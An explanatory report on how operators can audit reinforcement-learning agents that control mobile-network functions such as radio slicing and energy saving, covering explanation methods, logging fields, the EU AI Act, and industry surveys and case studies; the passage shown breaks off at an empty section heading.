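# Explaining reinforcement-learning plans to the operators who audit automated network decisions

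## What is a reinforcement-learning plan, and what does it decide in a network?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes the state of a system, takes an action and receives a score for the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that score higher. Telecom operators (the companies that run networks, and the staff who supervise their automation) are beginning to use these agents for decisions that engineers used to make with fixed rules, such as how to divide radio capacity among services or when to switch off idle equipment.

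A trained agent outputs settings without giving reasons for them, but someone at the operator still has to approve the agent before it goes live, check afterwards what it did, and answer for the result. Auditing the agent means checking from evidence whether its decisions stayed within set limits and rested on acceptable reasons. Explanation information is the data that shows this person why the agent chose an action and what outcome it expected. This data can contain only what can be drawn from the agent's computation, which involves less than the word "plan" suggests.

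### An agent that shares out a base station

Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2021), in *ColO-RAN*, designed an agent that controls one base station. They tested it on Colosseum, a large wireless emulator, in a scenario modelled on central Rome with seven base stations and 42 users. Each base station has a 10 MHz channel divided into 50 physical resource blocks (PRBs), the units of radio capacity it allocates. Three slices share these blocks. A slice is a share of one physical network that the operator runs as a separate service with its own performance targets. The broadband slice carries video, the massive machine-type slice carries sensor data, and the low-latency slice carries delay-sensitive traffic. The training traffic is very uneven, with 4 Mbit/s for each broadband user, 89.3 kbit/s for each low-latency user and 44.6 kbit/s for each machine-type user.

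*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) reuses these agents in order to explain them, and its version is a convenient example. The *state* is the condition of the system as the agent observes it. For each slice, the base station reports three key performance indicators (KPIs): the transmission bitrate, the number of packets sent, and the size of the downlink buffer, which holds data waiting to go out to users. The agent receives ten readings of each KPI for each of three slices, or 90 numbers in all.

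The agent's *action* sets the number of PRBs and the scheduling rule for every slice. The scheduling rule determines how users within the slice share those PRBs. The three available rules are round robin, which serves users in turn; waterfilling, which distributes capacity according to channel quality; and proportional fair, which weighs each user's channel against the service that user has recently received.

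The *reward* is the score. It takes one KPI per slice, averages the ten readings and adds the three averages up with weights:

$$r_t = \sum_{l=1}^{3} w_l \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} i_{m,l}$$

Here $l$ runs over the slices, $i_{m,l}$ is the $m$-th reading of the KPI rewarded for slice $l$, and $w_l$ is the weight of that slice. The KPI is bitrate for broadband and packets sent for machine-type, both with positive weights. For low-latency it is buffer size, with a negative weight because a long queue means delay. Fiandrino and colleagues trained one agent with weights that favour broadband and another with weights that favour low latency. Nothing outside those three terms affects the reward, including other readings the agent receives, such as the size of the broadband buffer.

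Suppose the split is 36 PRBs for broadband, 9 for low-latency and 5 for machine-type traffic, and the agent's next action moves six PRBs from broadband to low-latency, leaving the scheduling rules unchanged. The new split is 30, 15 and 5. This example is invented, but real decisions look much like it. The main agent trained by Polese and colleagues most often chose 36 for broadband, 11 for low-latency and 3 for machine-type. They also trained a variant with a shorter list of permitted actions, which most often chose 36, 5 and 9 and failed to keep the low-latency buffer small. Its list did not include the split that the main agent chose most often. An apparent preference for machine-type traffic can therefore come from the designer's list of permitted actions, and nobody would discover this by studying the variant's decisions alone.

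### Discounting, policies and Q-values

Moving six blocks costs broadband users some bitrate at once, while the low-latency queue may need several steps to drain. An agent that looked only at the next reward might never make the move. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the expected discounted reward, which Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, write as

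$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In this formula, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward three steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^3$.

A calculation with made-up figures shows that $\gamma$ can change which action is better. Suppose keeping the old split would bring rewards of 5, 4 and 3 over the next three steps as the queue grows, and moving the six blocks would bring 4, 5 and 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, keeping is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 4 + 0.81 \times 3 = 11.03$ and moving is worth 12.55, so moving is better. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the totals are 5.43 and 4.55, so keeping is better, even though the network and the reward are the same.

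The symbol $\pi$ stands for the *policy*, the learned rule that maps each observed state to an action or to probabilities over actions. (Network engineers also use "policy" for a rule that an operator writes by hand.) Many policies involve chance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Natalino, 2024) describes an optical-network agent in which a neural network gives every action a probability and the software draws one at random. The same state can therefore lead to different actions, so an engineer who wants to replay a decision exactly needs a record of both the state and the draw.

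A *Q-value* scores a single action. It is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following its policy from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^{2} r_2 + \gamma^{3} r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for action $a$, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards for later steps, in which the policy picks the actions. In the simplest systems, the Q-values sit in a table with one row per state and one column per action. Natalino shows a toy table in which one state has the values 10, 5 and 1 and another has 3, 8 and 4. The agent takes the action with the highest value in the current state's row. Such a table is quite easy to audit, but it is impractical for the base station, since 90 readings rounded to ten levels each would need $10^{90}$ rows. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with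 a neural network that estimates the values, or the action probabilities, from the state.

Whether the network estimates Q-values or action probabilities matters a good deal for explanation. Lu and colleagues separate value-based methods, which learn a Q-value for every action, from policy-gradient methods, which learn the action probabilities directly. The slicing agent uses a policy-gradient method called proximal policy optimization, which trains an "actor" network that picks actions and a "critic" network that helps to train the actor. In the usual form of the algorithm, the critic estimates the value of a state, averaged over the actions the policy might take there. Such an agent doesn't store separate scores for 30/15/5 and 36/9/5, so anyone who wants to compare them, or to split a Q-value into one part per objective, has to estimate the numbers separately.

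### From a policy to a plan

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that takes an agent from its current state to a goal, and a policy as a mapping from any state to the desired action in that state. A classical planner works from an explicit model of which actions are available and what each one changes. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a plan is valid for a model if carrying it out leads to a state that satisfies the goal, and optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. An auditor can check each step of a plan against the model and find the one that fails.

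Some papers use "plan" and "policy" interchangeably. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) does so because the plan can be derived from the policy. This reasoning holds in a predictable world, where one can apply the policy, see which state follows, and apply it again, but it fits a mobile network poorly. The next state depends on how many users arrive and how their channels fade, the policy may draw actions at random, and slicing has no final goal state at which the sequence would stop. The policy can produce many different sequences from the same starting state.

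A learned agent's plan is the sequence of actions its policy would take from a given state, together with the outcomes the agent predicts for them. The agent doesn't output this whole sequence. It outputs one split, 30/15/5, waits for new readings and then outputs the next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that explanation methods for planning can address the planning algorithm, the model of the problem or the plan. For the slicing agent, only the algorithm is explicit, because the agent learned from data without building a model of the network.

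Engineers can reconstruct the plan by simulation. They load the recorded state into a simulator, let the policy act, feed the simulated result back to the policy and repeat. They run this many times to see which sequences of actions are common. The results are only as accurate as the simulator, and Lu and colleagues warn that even costly, detailed simulators may miss the randomness and vendor-specific behaviour of a live network.

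The other route uses the agent's value estimates. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) presents a way to recover the chain of events an agent intended when it chose an action, using what the agent learned in training. The recovered chain is mathematically guaranteed to agree with the agent's Q-values. The paper compares this learned "belief" with forward simulation for two blackjack players, one well trained and one trained on a small, fixed set of past games. In an audit, a simulation estimates what the six extra blocks will probably do to the queue, while the learned belief shows what the agent expected them to do. That expectation may be quite wrong if the training data were thin, but an auditor needs it to explain why the agent acted.

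### What hides the reasons

The slicing agent is small by current standards. Its actor has five layers of 30 artificial neurons, with about 3,600 learned weights between the layers. That is already too many to read, and no single weight corresponds to anything a radio engineer would recognise.

The inputs are a worse obstacle to explanation. Before the 90 readings reach the actor, an autoencoder compresses the 30 readings of each slice into 3 values. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to squeeze data into fewer numbers from which it can rebuild the original. Polese and colleagues had good engineering reasons for using one. The agent generally performed better with the compression than without, and because they trained the autoencoder with some readings blanked out, the agent keeps working when live measurements go missing. But an explanation of the actor's decision now refers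 to compressed values that have no name. "The second compressed value was high" doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the low-latency queue was growing.

Actions that set several parameters at once add to the difficulty. If each of three slices can use any of three scheduling rules, there are 27 combinations for every possible PRB split. If broadband bitrate falls after an action that changed both the split and a scheduling rule, an auditor can't tell from the log which change caused the fall. Fiandrino and colleagues also point to memory as a problem, because an action may depend on earlier actions, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A short queue in the low-latency slice might be a reason for the agent to take blocks away from that slice, but it might equally be the result of the agent having just given the slice 15 blocks.

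The agent acts on a slightly stale and incomplete approximation of the network's state, because measurements are sampled, averaged and delayed in transit before they reach it.

### Two controllers and their time budgets

The slicing agent runs within a standard architecture specified by the O-RAN Alliance, an industry consortium, for radio access networks (the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's core) with open interfaces between components from different vendors. The architecture has two controllers that can host third-party software. The *near-real-time controller* runs control loops that take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. Its applications are called xApps, and the slicing agent is one of them. The *non-real-time controller* handles everything slower than 1 second, including data collection and model training, and sends guidance to the near-real-time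 controller. Its applications are called rApps. Researchers have proposed a third kind of application, dApps, for decisions under 10 milliseconds, but Lu and colleagues report that the O-RAN specifications do not yet include them as a standard tier.

These time scales limit what an explanation can do. In the experiments of Fiandrino and colleagues, the agent acts on measurements taken about 250 milliseconds after its previous action. At that pace, one base station produces roughly 345,000 decisions a day. To stop a bad action, an explanation must be ready within the same 250 milliseconds. Computing time matters much less for an audit the following week, provided somebody kept the states and actions.

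These agents control more than slices. Ericsson's *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks* describes agents that tune antenna tilt and transmit power, where the settings of neighbouring cells affect one another. By Ericsson's own figures, agents trained in simulators and emulators raised downlink throughput per user by 12 percent in one operator's live network and cut transmit power by 20 percent in another's. The survey by Lu and colleagues covers agents that admit or refuse requests for new slices, steer users between cells, or put radio equipment to sleep, the last on a timescale of minutes to hours. In fixed networks, Natalino describes an agent that picks a route and a block of optical spectrum for each incoming connection request. The slower tasks leave time for a person to review a proposed action before it takes effect, but near-real-time slicing does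 not.

### Local, global and post-hoc explanations

*TREX* (2026) summarises two ways of classifying methods in explainable reinforcement learning, one of which is by scope. A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the agent chose 30/15/5 at a given step. A *global* explanation describes the policy's overall behaviour, such as the conditions under which it takes capacity away from broadband. An engineer investigating a complaint about slow video last Tuesday needs a local explanation, while a manager deciding whether to deploy the agent on a thousand sites needs a global one. A set of local explanations does not quite amount to a global one, because the logged states may omit the conditions that cause trouble.

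Explanations also differ in when they arise. Engineers can build an agent that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree or a short program, which the literature calls intrinsic explainability. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained policy without changing it. Fiandrino and colleagues regard decision trees as easy to follow in relatively simple and confined tasks, but the slicing agent's task is not of that kind. Their own explainer is therefore post-hoc, and it builds a graph from the agent's past actions and the KPI readings that followed. Any post-hoc method gives the operator an account of the policy produced by a separate program, and that account can be wrong even while the policy works exactly as before.

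## Why do operators need explanations to audit automated decisions?

For the decision described above, an operator's log might record only that the slicing agent changed the split from 36/9/5 to 30/15/5 at 14:05 and left the scheduling rules unchanged. The next readings show a shorter low-latency queue and a lower broadband bitrate. An auditor with this record knows what changed and what followed, but the change could have had several quite different causes.

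If the low-latency queue had been growing, the agent did what its designers intended and nobody needs to act. If a faulty counter showed broadband sending almost no packets, the agent took capacity from a slice that only looked idle. It will do so again whenever the counter fails, perhaps when broadband is busy. The move may also have been chance. If the policy gives 30/15/5 a probability of 2 percent in that state, the agent will choose it there about once in 50 decisions, and someone should ask whether a live agent ought to draw actions at random. The queue shortens in all three cases because the low-latency slice has six more blocks, so an operator can't tell from the queue which explanation is correct.

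Performance figures can also mislead, because the reward adds three terms and a gain in one can hide a loss in another. For example, with weights of 1, 1 and −1 and invented, rescaled readings of 0.6 for broadband bitrate, 0.5 for machine-type packets and 0.2 for the low-latency buffer, the reward is 0.9. If the bitrate rises to 0.8 and the buffer to 0.35, the reward rises to 0.95, even though the queue of delay-sensitive traffic has grown by 75 percent. Separate figures for each slice would show the longer queue, but not whether the agent predicted that it would drain within a few steps or had simply learned that a higher broadband bitrate increases the reward more.

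Guy Lupo leads work on trustworthy AI at TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers. In TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, he warns that logs may not be enough, because an operator has to be able to reconstruct a decision as well as know that it happened. His questions include where the model came from, what data trained it, which agent acted, whether it had permission, and why it decided as it did. Operators can answer all of these questions except the last from careful records. To answer the last, they need information computed from the policy itself.

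### Who uses the explanation

"Why did the agent do that?" means different things to different people, because each of them has a different decision to make.

| Who asks | What they must decide | What they would ask about the slicing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who approves a policy for live use | Release it, restrict it to some sites or send it back | In which conditions does it take capacity from broadband? |
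| Operations-centre shift | Leave it running, override it or return to fixed rules | Is it reacting to real traffic or to a bad reading? |
| Investigator after an outage | What caused the failure and what would prevent another | Did the 14:05 change contribute, and would the agent repeat it? |
| Vendor's developer | Whether to change the reward, the inputs or the permitted actions | Which part of the reward made 30/15/5 look better? |
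| Internal or outside auditor | Whether to accept the operator's claim that the agent is under control | Do the reasons behind a sample of decisions fit the operator's own rules? |
| Regulator | Whether to demand a correction or impose a penalty | Who was supervising the agent, and what did they do when it failed? |
| Customer with a service guarantee | Accept the operator's account or claim compensation | Why did the low-latency slice miss its target? |

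The operations-centre shift has the least time. Its staff can't review individual reallocations as fast as the slicing agent makes them, so in practice they judge whether to trust the agent for the next hour. The investigator has days, but needs an explanation based on the policy version and readings from the afternoon under investigation. If the vendor has since retrained the agent, explaining its current policy is of little use.

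Ericsson's white paper *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) describes network slices sold under agreements that carry a penalty if the network misses an agreed target. It proposes using AI to predict such misses and explanation methods to find their root cause. The operator then holds the explanation that determines whether it owes the customer money, so the customer has good reason to want an explanation that someone outside the operator can check.

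Some users need a less technical account than others. In *Leveraging LLMs to eXplain DRL Decisions for Transparent 6G Network Slicing*, Ameur, Brik and Ksentini built a chatbot that explains the decisions of an agent that admits or refuses requests for new network slices. A user first gives a profile, such as "AI expert" or "NSL leader" (a manager responsible for network slices). Technical users can then choose between a local explanation and a global one, which here covers only a sequence of decisions. The chatbot's language model writes its answer from the output of a separate explanation method.

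Their agent is a good example of why reasons matter to an audit. It observes free processing capacity and bandwidth, and sets a weight for each of three service types. Its reward is the provider's profit, which for each accepted slice is

$$p = (\text{revenue} - \text{cost}) \times \text{operating time}$$

Suppose a network has capacity left for only one of two slice requests. The first would bring in 10 units of revenue an hour and cost 4 units an hour for five hours, a profit of 30. The second would bring in 8 and cost 3 an hour for eight hours, a profit of 40. A well-trained agent favours the second, even if the refused customer needed the slice more urgently. The log records a refusal, which a reader might attribute to a shortage of capacity. An explanation would show that the agent chose on price and duration. That may be acceptable, but the operator should know it before telling the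 customer that the network was full.

Developers can use the same information to repair the agent. Ameur and colleagues point out that an explanation helps developers troubleshoot the reward function, since an agent that maximises a badly specified reward can be working exactly as built. They also warn that a language model may generate text that its input doesn't support. If a manager and an engineer read different versions of an explanation, an auditor needs the underlying data to check that the versions agree.

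### How much evidence operators have

TM Forum and IBM's Institute for Business Value surveyed 130 AI decision-makers across 130 operators worldwide (TM Forum, 2026). Newman, TM Forum's chief analyst, reports in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* that 72 percent of respondents (about 94) were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14 percent of all the operators (about 18) could produce evidence that an outsider could review.

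Operators' deployment and governance of AI moved roughly in step in the survey, which was designed to test whether they were deploying AI faster than they could govern it. Newman instead sees a gap between governance (the rules and the means of monitoring them) and assurance (evidence that people and systems follow the rules in practice).

The respondents were judging their own programmes, and the question covered AI in general. The share of operators that could explain a reinforcement-learning decision may well be smaller than 14 percent, since an operator could offer test reports and approval records as evidence without being able to explain any single action. TM Forum also has an interest in the result, because it is now building a certification to close the gap. But respondents had little to gain by admitting that they lacked evidence, so the low figure is easier to believe than the high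 one.

Customers seem to want this evidence too. TelecomTV's *Governance and assurance key to telco sovereign AI success* reports TM Forum research on sovereign AI, AI kept under national or organisational control. Operators told TM Forum that their customers now care less about where AI runs than about how it behaves, including whether someone can audit its decisions and supply evidence for them. Only 43 percent of operators were already investing in the governance, audit and assurance needed to meet this demand.

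In October 2026 TM Forum and the consultancy Accenture announced the Trustworthy AI Governance Certification. TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* reports that it will measure an operator's maturity, workforce readiness and operational accountability. ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and ten founding operators support it. Its framework covers policy, people, process and platform controls, and operators will have to provide evidence of how they apply these controls and how well the controls work. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* says a multi-year collaboration "will result in" the certification, so it has no track record yet.

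As described, the scheme examines how an organisation controls its AI. Certification could show that the operator has a procedure for reviewing the slicing agent and that staff follow it, but the reviewer would still need to find out why the agent moved six blocks at 14:05.

### The Ericsson and Telenor energy-saving agent

Few published accounts describe operators using explanations with a live reinforcement-learning agent. The most complete one in this report comes from Ericsson, which supplied the technology, and it includes no independent evaluation.

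The project grew out of an agreement between Ericsson and the Norwegian operator Telenor. Its two aims were to save energy and improve performance in radio networks, and to develop explainable AI (Ericsson, 2023). The partners trained an agent in a simulator, where it learned over millions of attempts to cut power use without harming service. Preliminary results in Telenor's *How can AI agents ensure a self-driving and more sustainable future* show a potential extra energy saving of 3 percent and 17 percent fewer violations of a 20 Mbit/s throughput limit. At that point, Telenor had not yet verified the work in a real network. In March 2025 the partners announced a proof of concept, and Telenor put the simulated saving at up to 4 percent of the energy radio units use, on top of the savings from power-saving features already running.

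Ericsson's white paper of June 2026 says that a customer network later deployed the work. Before the agent went live, engineers checked that the model was correct using SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which gives each input a score for how far it pushed the agent's output up or down. The inputs included throughput and utilisation on different layers, which in radio networks usually means frequency bands covering the same area. An engineer would expect heavy use of a layer to push the agent towards keeping equipment on, so a score in the opposite direction would be a reason to delay deployment.

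After deployment, engineers used Autonomous Policy Explanations (APE) to check whether the agent behaved as they had expected. APE answers typed questions from a record of past states and actions. In the white paper's example, the system answers a question about when it activates an antenna with two conditions: low throughput on layer 2 (marked 86 percent), and high utilisation of layers 1 and 3 together with low throughput on layer 2 (marked 67 percent). The white paper doesn't define the percentages.

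The answer is easy to read but harder to audit. Throughput on a layer can be low because too many users are competing for it or because hardly anyone is using it, and only the first is a reason to switch on more equipment. High utilisation on the neighbouring layers points to congestion, but the condition with the higher percentage is low throughput alone, which fits either explanation. An engineer would have to check the recorded states to find out which situation the agent had met. Ericsson's own researchers, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), tested APE in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* and describe ensuring the correctness of textual explanations as a continuing challenge.

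Ericsson reports that the explanations established the customer's trust in moving the model from the simulator to the live network. It gives no energy saving from that network, no number of sites and no example of an explanation exposing a fault. For the deployment, it cites the March 2025 announcement, which covers only the proof of concept and the simulated saving. The case shows that a vendor thinks explanations are useful when an agent moves from simulation to live use. It is unknown whether they caught anything that ordinary testing would have missed, and the customer's trust would have grown in the same way if the explanations had been plausible but wrong.

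### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use, and its second point covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 defines critical digital infrastructure by reference to a 2022 directive, whose list includes providers of public electronic communications networks. Mobile networks therefore count as critical digital infrastructure, and whether the agent is high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component. The definitions and articles below follow the Act as adopted in 2024.

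Article 3 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Recital 55 is narrower for infrastructure, describing systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres, and it excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

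On that description, an agent that divides capacity among video, sensors and delay-sensitive traffic is probably not high-risk, and neither is one that saves energy in the ordinary way. An agent that can switch off the only cell covering a stretch of road is harder to classify. It could leave people unable to call an ambulance, which fits the Article 3 wording about malfunction, but its job is to save power, which doesn't fit the recital's wording about protection. A recital guides the reading of an article but can't override it, so an operator with such an agent has to decide whether the agent is high-risk and should record how it decided.

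If the agent is high-risk, the Act divides the duties between the *provider*, who develops it and puts it on the market or into service, and the *deployer*, who uses it. These will usually be the vendor and the operator, but an operator that builds its own agent can be both.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and it does not require a log to include the reason for an action. The bare 14:05 entry might therefore be enough, provided the logs as a whole allow the required tracing.

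Article 13 comes closer to requiring explanation. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, "where applicable", its technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Ameur and colleagues, writing while the law was still a proposal, took Article 13 to emphasise that AI systems should be explainable. The adopted text lets the provider choose how to make outputs interpretable and doesn't require a separate explanation for each one.

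Article 14 requires the system's design to let the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For the slicing agent, a safe state could be a return to a fixed split of 36/9/5. An operations-centre shift could stop the agent with a switch and no explanation, but it would struggle to interpret the agent's output without one.

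Article 26 requires the operator, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if the operator has reason to think it presents a risk. The operator must also keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In six months, the slicing agent makes about 63 million decisions at one base station. An auditor will examine only a sample of them, and choosing that sample matters as much as explaining any one decision in it.

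Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an Annex III system played in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them, but it excludes the critical-infrastructure systems listed under point 2 of the Annex. The customer in the table whose low-latency slice missed its target therefore needs to find a right to an explanation in the contract or another law.

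None of these high-risk duties applies yet. TM Forum's June press release gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU's Digital Omnibus has since postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

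### What 3GPP and ETSI add

Telecom standards add little that an auditor could enforce. 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network specifications, describes explainability as one element of trustworthy machine learning in TR 28.908, a technical report on managing AI in those networks. But 3GPP technical reports are studies and impose no requirements on vendors or operators.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has a specification on the explicability and transparency of AI processing, TS 104 224. It covers AI in general, and compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Ameur and colleagues also refer to ETSI's group on zero-touch management, which works on running networks without manual intervention, but they say only that explainability "could be important" there.

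Ericsson describes putting explanations in standardised reports on an intent, which is a goal an operator sets for the network without specifying how to meet it. Such a report can show the business side that the network missed its latency target, but explaining why a learned policy picked one split over another requires lower-level detail. More detailed obligations may come from the AI Act's harmonised standards, which European bodies are writing and Ericsson describes as still emerging. For now, an operator that wants explanation information from its vendor should require it in the purchase contract.

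### Would tests and hard limits be enough?

Many engineers would rather work on hard limits than on explanations. An explanation can be wrong, and it usually reaches a person after the action has taken effect. A hard limit works regardless of how the agent chose the action. If a rule outside the agent blocks any split that leaves the low-latency slice with fewer than five PRBs, the slice keeps at least five even when the policy is faulty and nobody understands it.

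*TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reports that TM Forum is urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions as they bring AI into production. At a TM Forum hackathon in Dallas, more than 200 developers in 40 teams built controls for a simulated autonomous network. According to TelecomTV, the winning team, from Infosys, built a control that stopped operations that breached preset limits and passed the decision to a person. Ericsson's white paper recommends human approval before dangerous operations, but advises fixed algorithmic guards where approval is impractical because a system acts faster than people can react. That advice concerns agents built on language models, but the slicing agent has the same problem.

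Tests can also reveal a good deal about an agent without explaining its reasons. Ericsson describes two kinds. In an invariance test, engineers change an input that shouldn't matter and check that the output stays the same. In a directional expectation test, they change an input that should matter and check that the output moves the right way. For example, they could lengthen the low-latency slice's queue in a recorded state and check that the slicing agent doesn't respond by taking blocks away from that slice.

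This is a strong case for limits as prevention, but they cover only the dangers that someone foresaw and could write down. The 30/15/5 split breaks no sensible limit, yet the agent may have chosen it because of a dead counter. Blocking an action also doesn't fix the fault behind it, so operators still need to find out why a policy runs into the same limit forty times a day.

Tests have a similar gap, since somebody must choose which states to try. Even an imperfect explanation can help with that choice. If attribution scores suggest that the broadband packet counter has a large influence on the split, engineers know to test what happens when that counter freezes. The test also checks the explanation, because if the agent ignores the frozen counter, the scores were misleading. Directional tests already examine the agent's reasons, since they check whether it responds to the queue in the way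 its designers claim.

Some designs combine the two approaches. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DeRAN, which trains a readable "student" policy to imitate a neural-network "teacher" and adds a shield that constrains the actions. The evaluation uses an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones and covers slicing and the handover of users between cells. The tests cover whether people can audit the student against a specification, whether it keeps the teacher's performance, and whether it runs fast enough for the near-real-time controller. An operator would need all three before replacing an opaque policy.

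An operator with limited money should probably install the limits first, because they protect users from the first day. An auditor could then confirm from the logs that the low-latency slice never fell below five blocks, but could not tell from them whether the agent would repeat the 14:05 move on an evening when the counter had failed and every broadband user was watching video.

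## What should the explanation information contain?

To learn whether the slicing agent would repeat the 14:05 move with a failed counter, an auditor has to load the readings the agent received, run the same version of the policy on them, run it again with the counter frozen, and compare the results. The log entry alone is not enough for this. What else the operator has to keep depends on the auditor's questions.

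| Question | Field that answers it | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | All 90 readings as the agent received them, with times and gaps | Whether a faulty or late measurement caused the action |
| What did it do? | The action the agent chose and the settings the base station applied | Whether the agent or a rule outside it produced the settings |
| What mattered most? | An attribution score for each input, which estimates how much that input contributed to the action | Whether the agent responded to the queue or to something irrelevant |
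| What did it expect? | A forecast of each KPI over the next few steps | Whether a bad result was a surprise or an accepted cost |
| What else could it have done? | The permitted actions, with forecasts for the main rivals | Whether the agent passed over a better action |
| Which goal or limit applied? | The reward weights, the operator's own target and the hard limits in force | Whether the agent pursued what the operator wanted |
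| How sure was it? | The probability of the chosen action and the spread of the forecasts | Whether chance picked an unlikely action |
| What then happened? | The KPI readings over the following steps | Whether the forecasts are any good |
| Which model acted? | Identifiers for the policy, the autoencoder and the software, and the random seed or draw | Whether a replay uses the same agent |

The record must contain the raw readings as well as the nine compressed values the actor works from. Storing only the compressed values would save space, but it could hide a dead counter, because the autoencoder that produces them learned to handle missing measurements. The record must also contain both the chosen action and the applied settings, because a hard limit may have changed the action before it was applied. An auditor who sees only the applied split could blame the agent for a decision that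 a fixed rule made.

The agent can't report which of the operator's goals it served, because it learned from a reward and was never given those goals. Suppose the operator wants delay below 10 milliseconds and the reward penalises a long buffer. A short buffer usually means a short delay, but on a very poor radio channel the delay can be long even when the buffer is short. The record therefore needs to show the reward weights next to the operator's target. Vulgarakis Feljan (2020), in *AI for zero touch systems with a focus on trustworthiness*, lists "Why this goal or sub-intent?" among the questions people ask an AI planner, along with why it took action A at step n and why it didn't take action B. For a learned agent, only the people who set the reward can answer the question about the goal, so the record should also name whoever approved the weights.

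An action's probability describes how the policy divides its choices, but it is easily misread as confidence that the action will work. A policy can give 99 percent to a poor action in a state unlike any in its training data. If the simulator is sound, the spread of the forecasts helps show how uncertain the outcome is. If the autoencoder rebuilds the readings badly from its compressed values, the state probably differs from the training data, and this check takes less computation than the forecasts.

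### A term without an agreed definition

"Explanation information" has no agreed definition in reinforcement learning, and no telecom standard or patent discussed here lists the fields it should contain. 3GPP's *Rel 19 pCR TR 28.858 ML explainability*, a text proposed for a study of AI management, describes explainable machine learning as a process that enables people to understand and trust a model's outputs, but doesn't specify what data this requires. The October 2024 draft of the study, 3GPP's *TR 28.858* (2024), has a clause on explainability that includes local explanations during training. An older report, 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2024), has an entry on inference history, which concerns tracking an AI function's decisions and their context. This history would cover what the agent observed and did, but not the reasons for its decisions.

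A patent application from the Royal Bank of Canada is more specific. According to Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Facilitating Explainability in Reinforcement Machine Learning*, the claimed system stores an agent's past inputs and outputs and sorts the input variables into correlated groups. It then sets one group to a default value, feeds the altered input back to the agent and measures how far the output moves. The data it keeps or displays include the past input, the past output, the groups and this distance, and one claim adds a written description of a group's importance. An operator could use these to learn what the agent saw, what it did and what mattered most. The US examiner issued a final rejection, partly on the ground that the claims describe an abstract idea.

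A US patent, *Architecture for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead builds explanations into the agent's states, actions and reward, so the agent learns from them. An operator whose contract says only "the vendor shall supply explanation information" could receive almost anything, and would do better to list the required fields.

### Recorded facts and inferred reasons

The inputs, the action, the random draw, the model version and the later readings are recorded facts. An auditor can check them against other logs, such as the base station's configuration history. Attribution scores, forecasts and rules that summarise the agent's behaviour are inferred reasons. A separate method computes them, and another method, or the same one with different settings, may give different results for the same decision. Each inferred field therefore needs the method's name, version and settings, and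 the time of computation.

The time of computation matters most for forecasts. If an engineer computes one a week later, using a simulator that colleagues have since tuned on data from that afternoon, it will look better than any forecast available at 14:05, and a reader who doesn't know its date will give the agent too much credit.

Some statements mix fact and inference. For example, "the change shortened the queue" combines the fact that the queue shortened after the change with the inference that the change caused it. The queue may instead have shortened because users left the cell in the same second.

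An operator that keeps the inputs and the policy can usually regenerate inferred reasons, such as attributions, if they are lost, but it cannot recover the inputs from the attributions alone. Archiving the policy takes little storage in this case, since the actor's roughly 3,600 weights occupy about 14 kB at four bytes each. The archive also needs the autoencoder, because if the vendor retrains it, what the actor receives will change even if the actor stays the same.

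### Replaying a decision that involved chance

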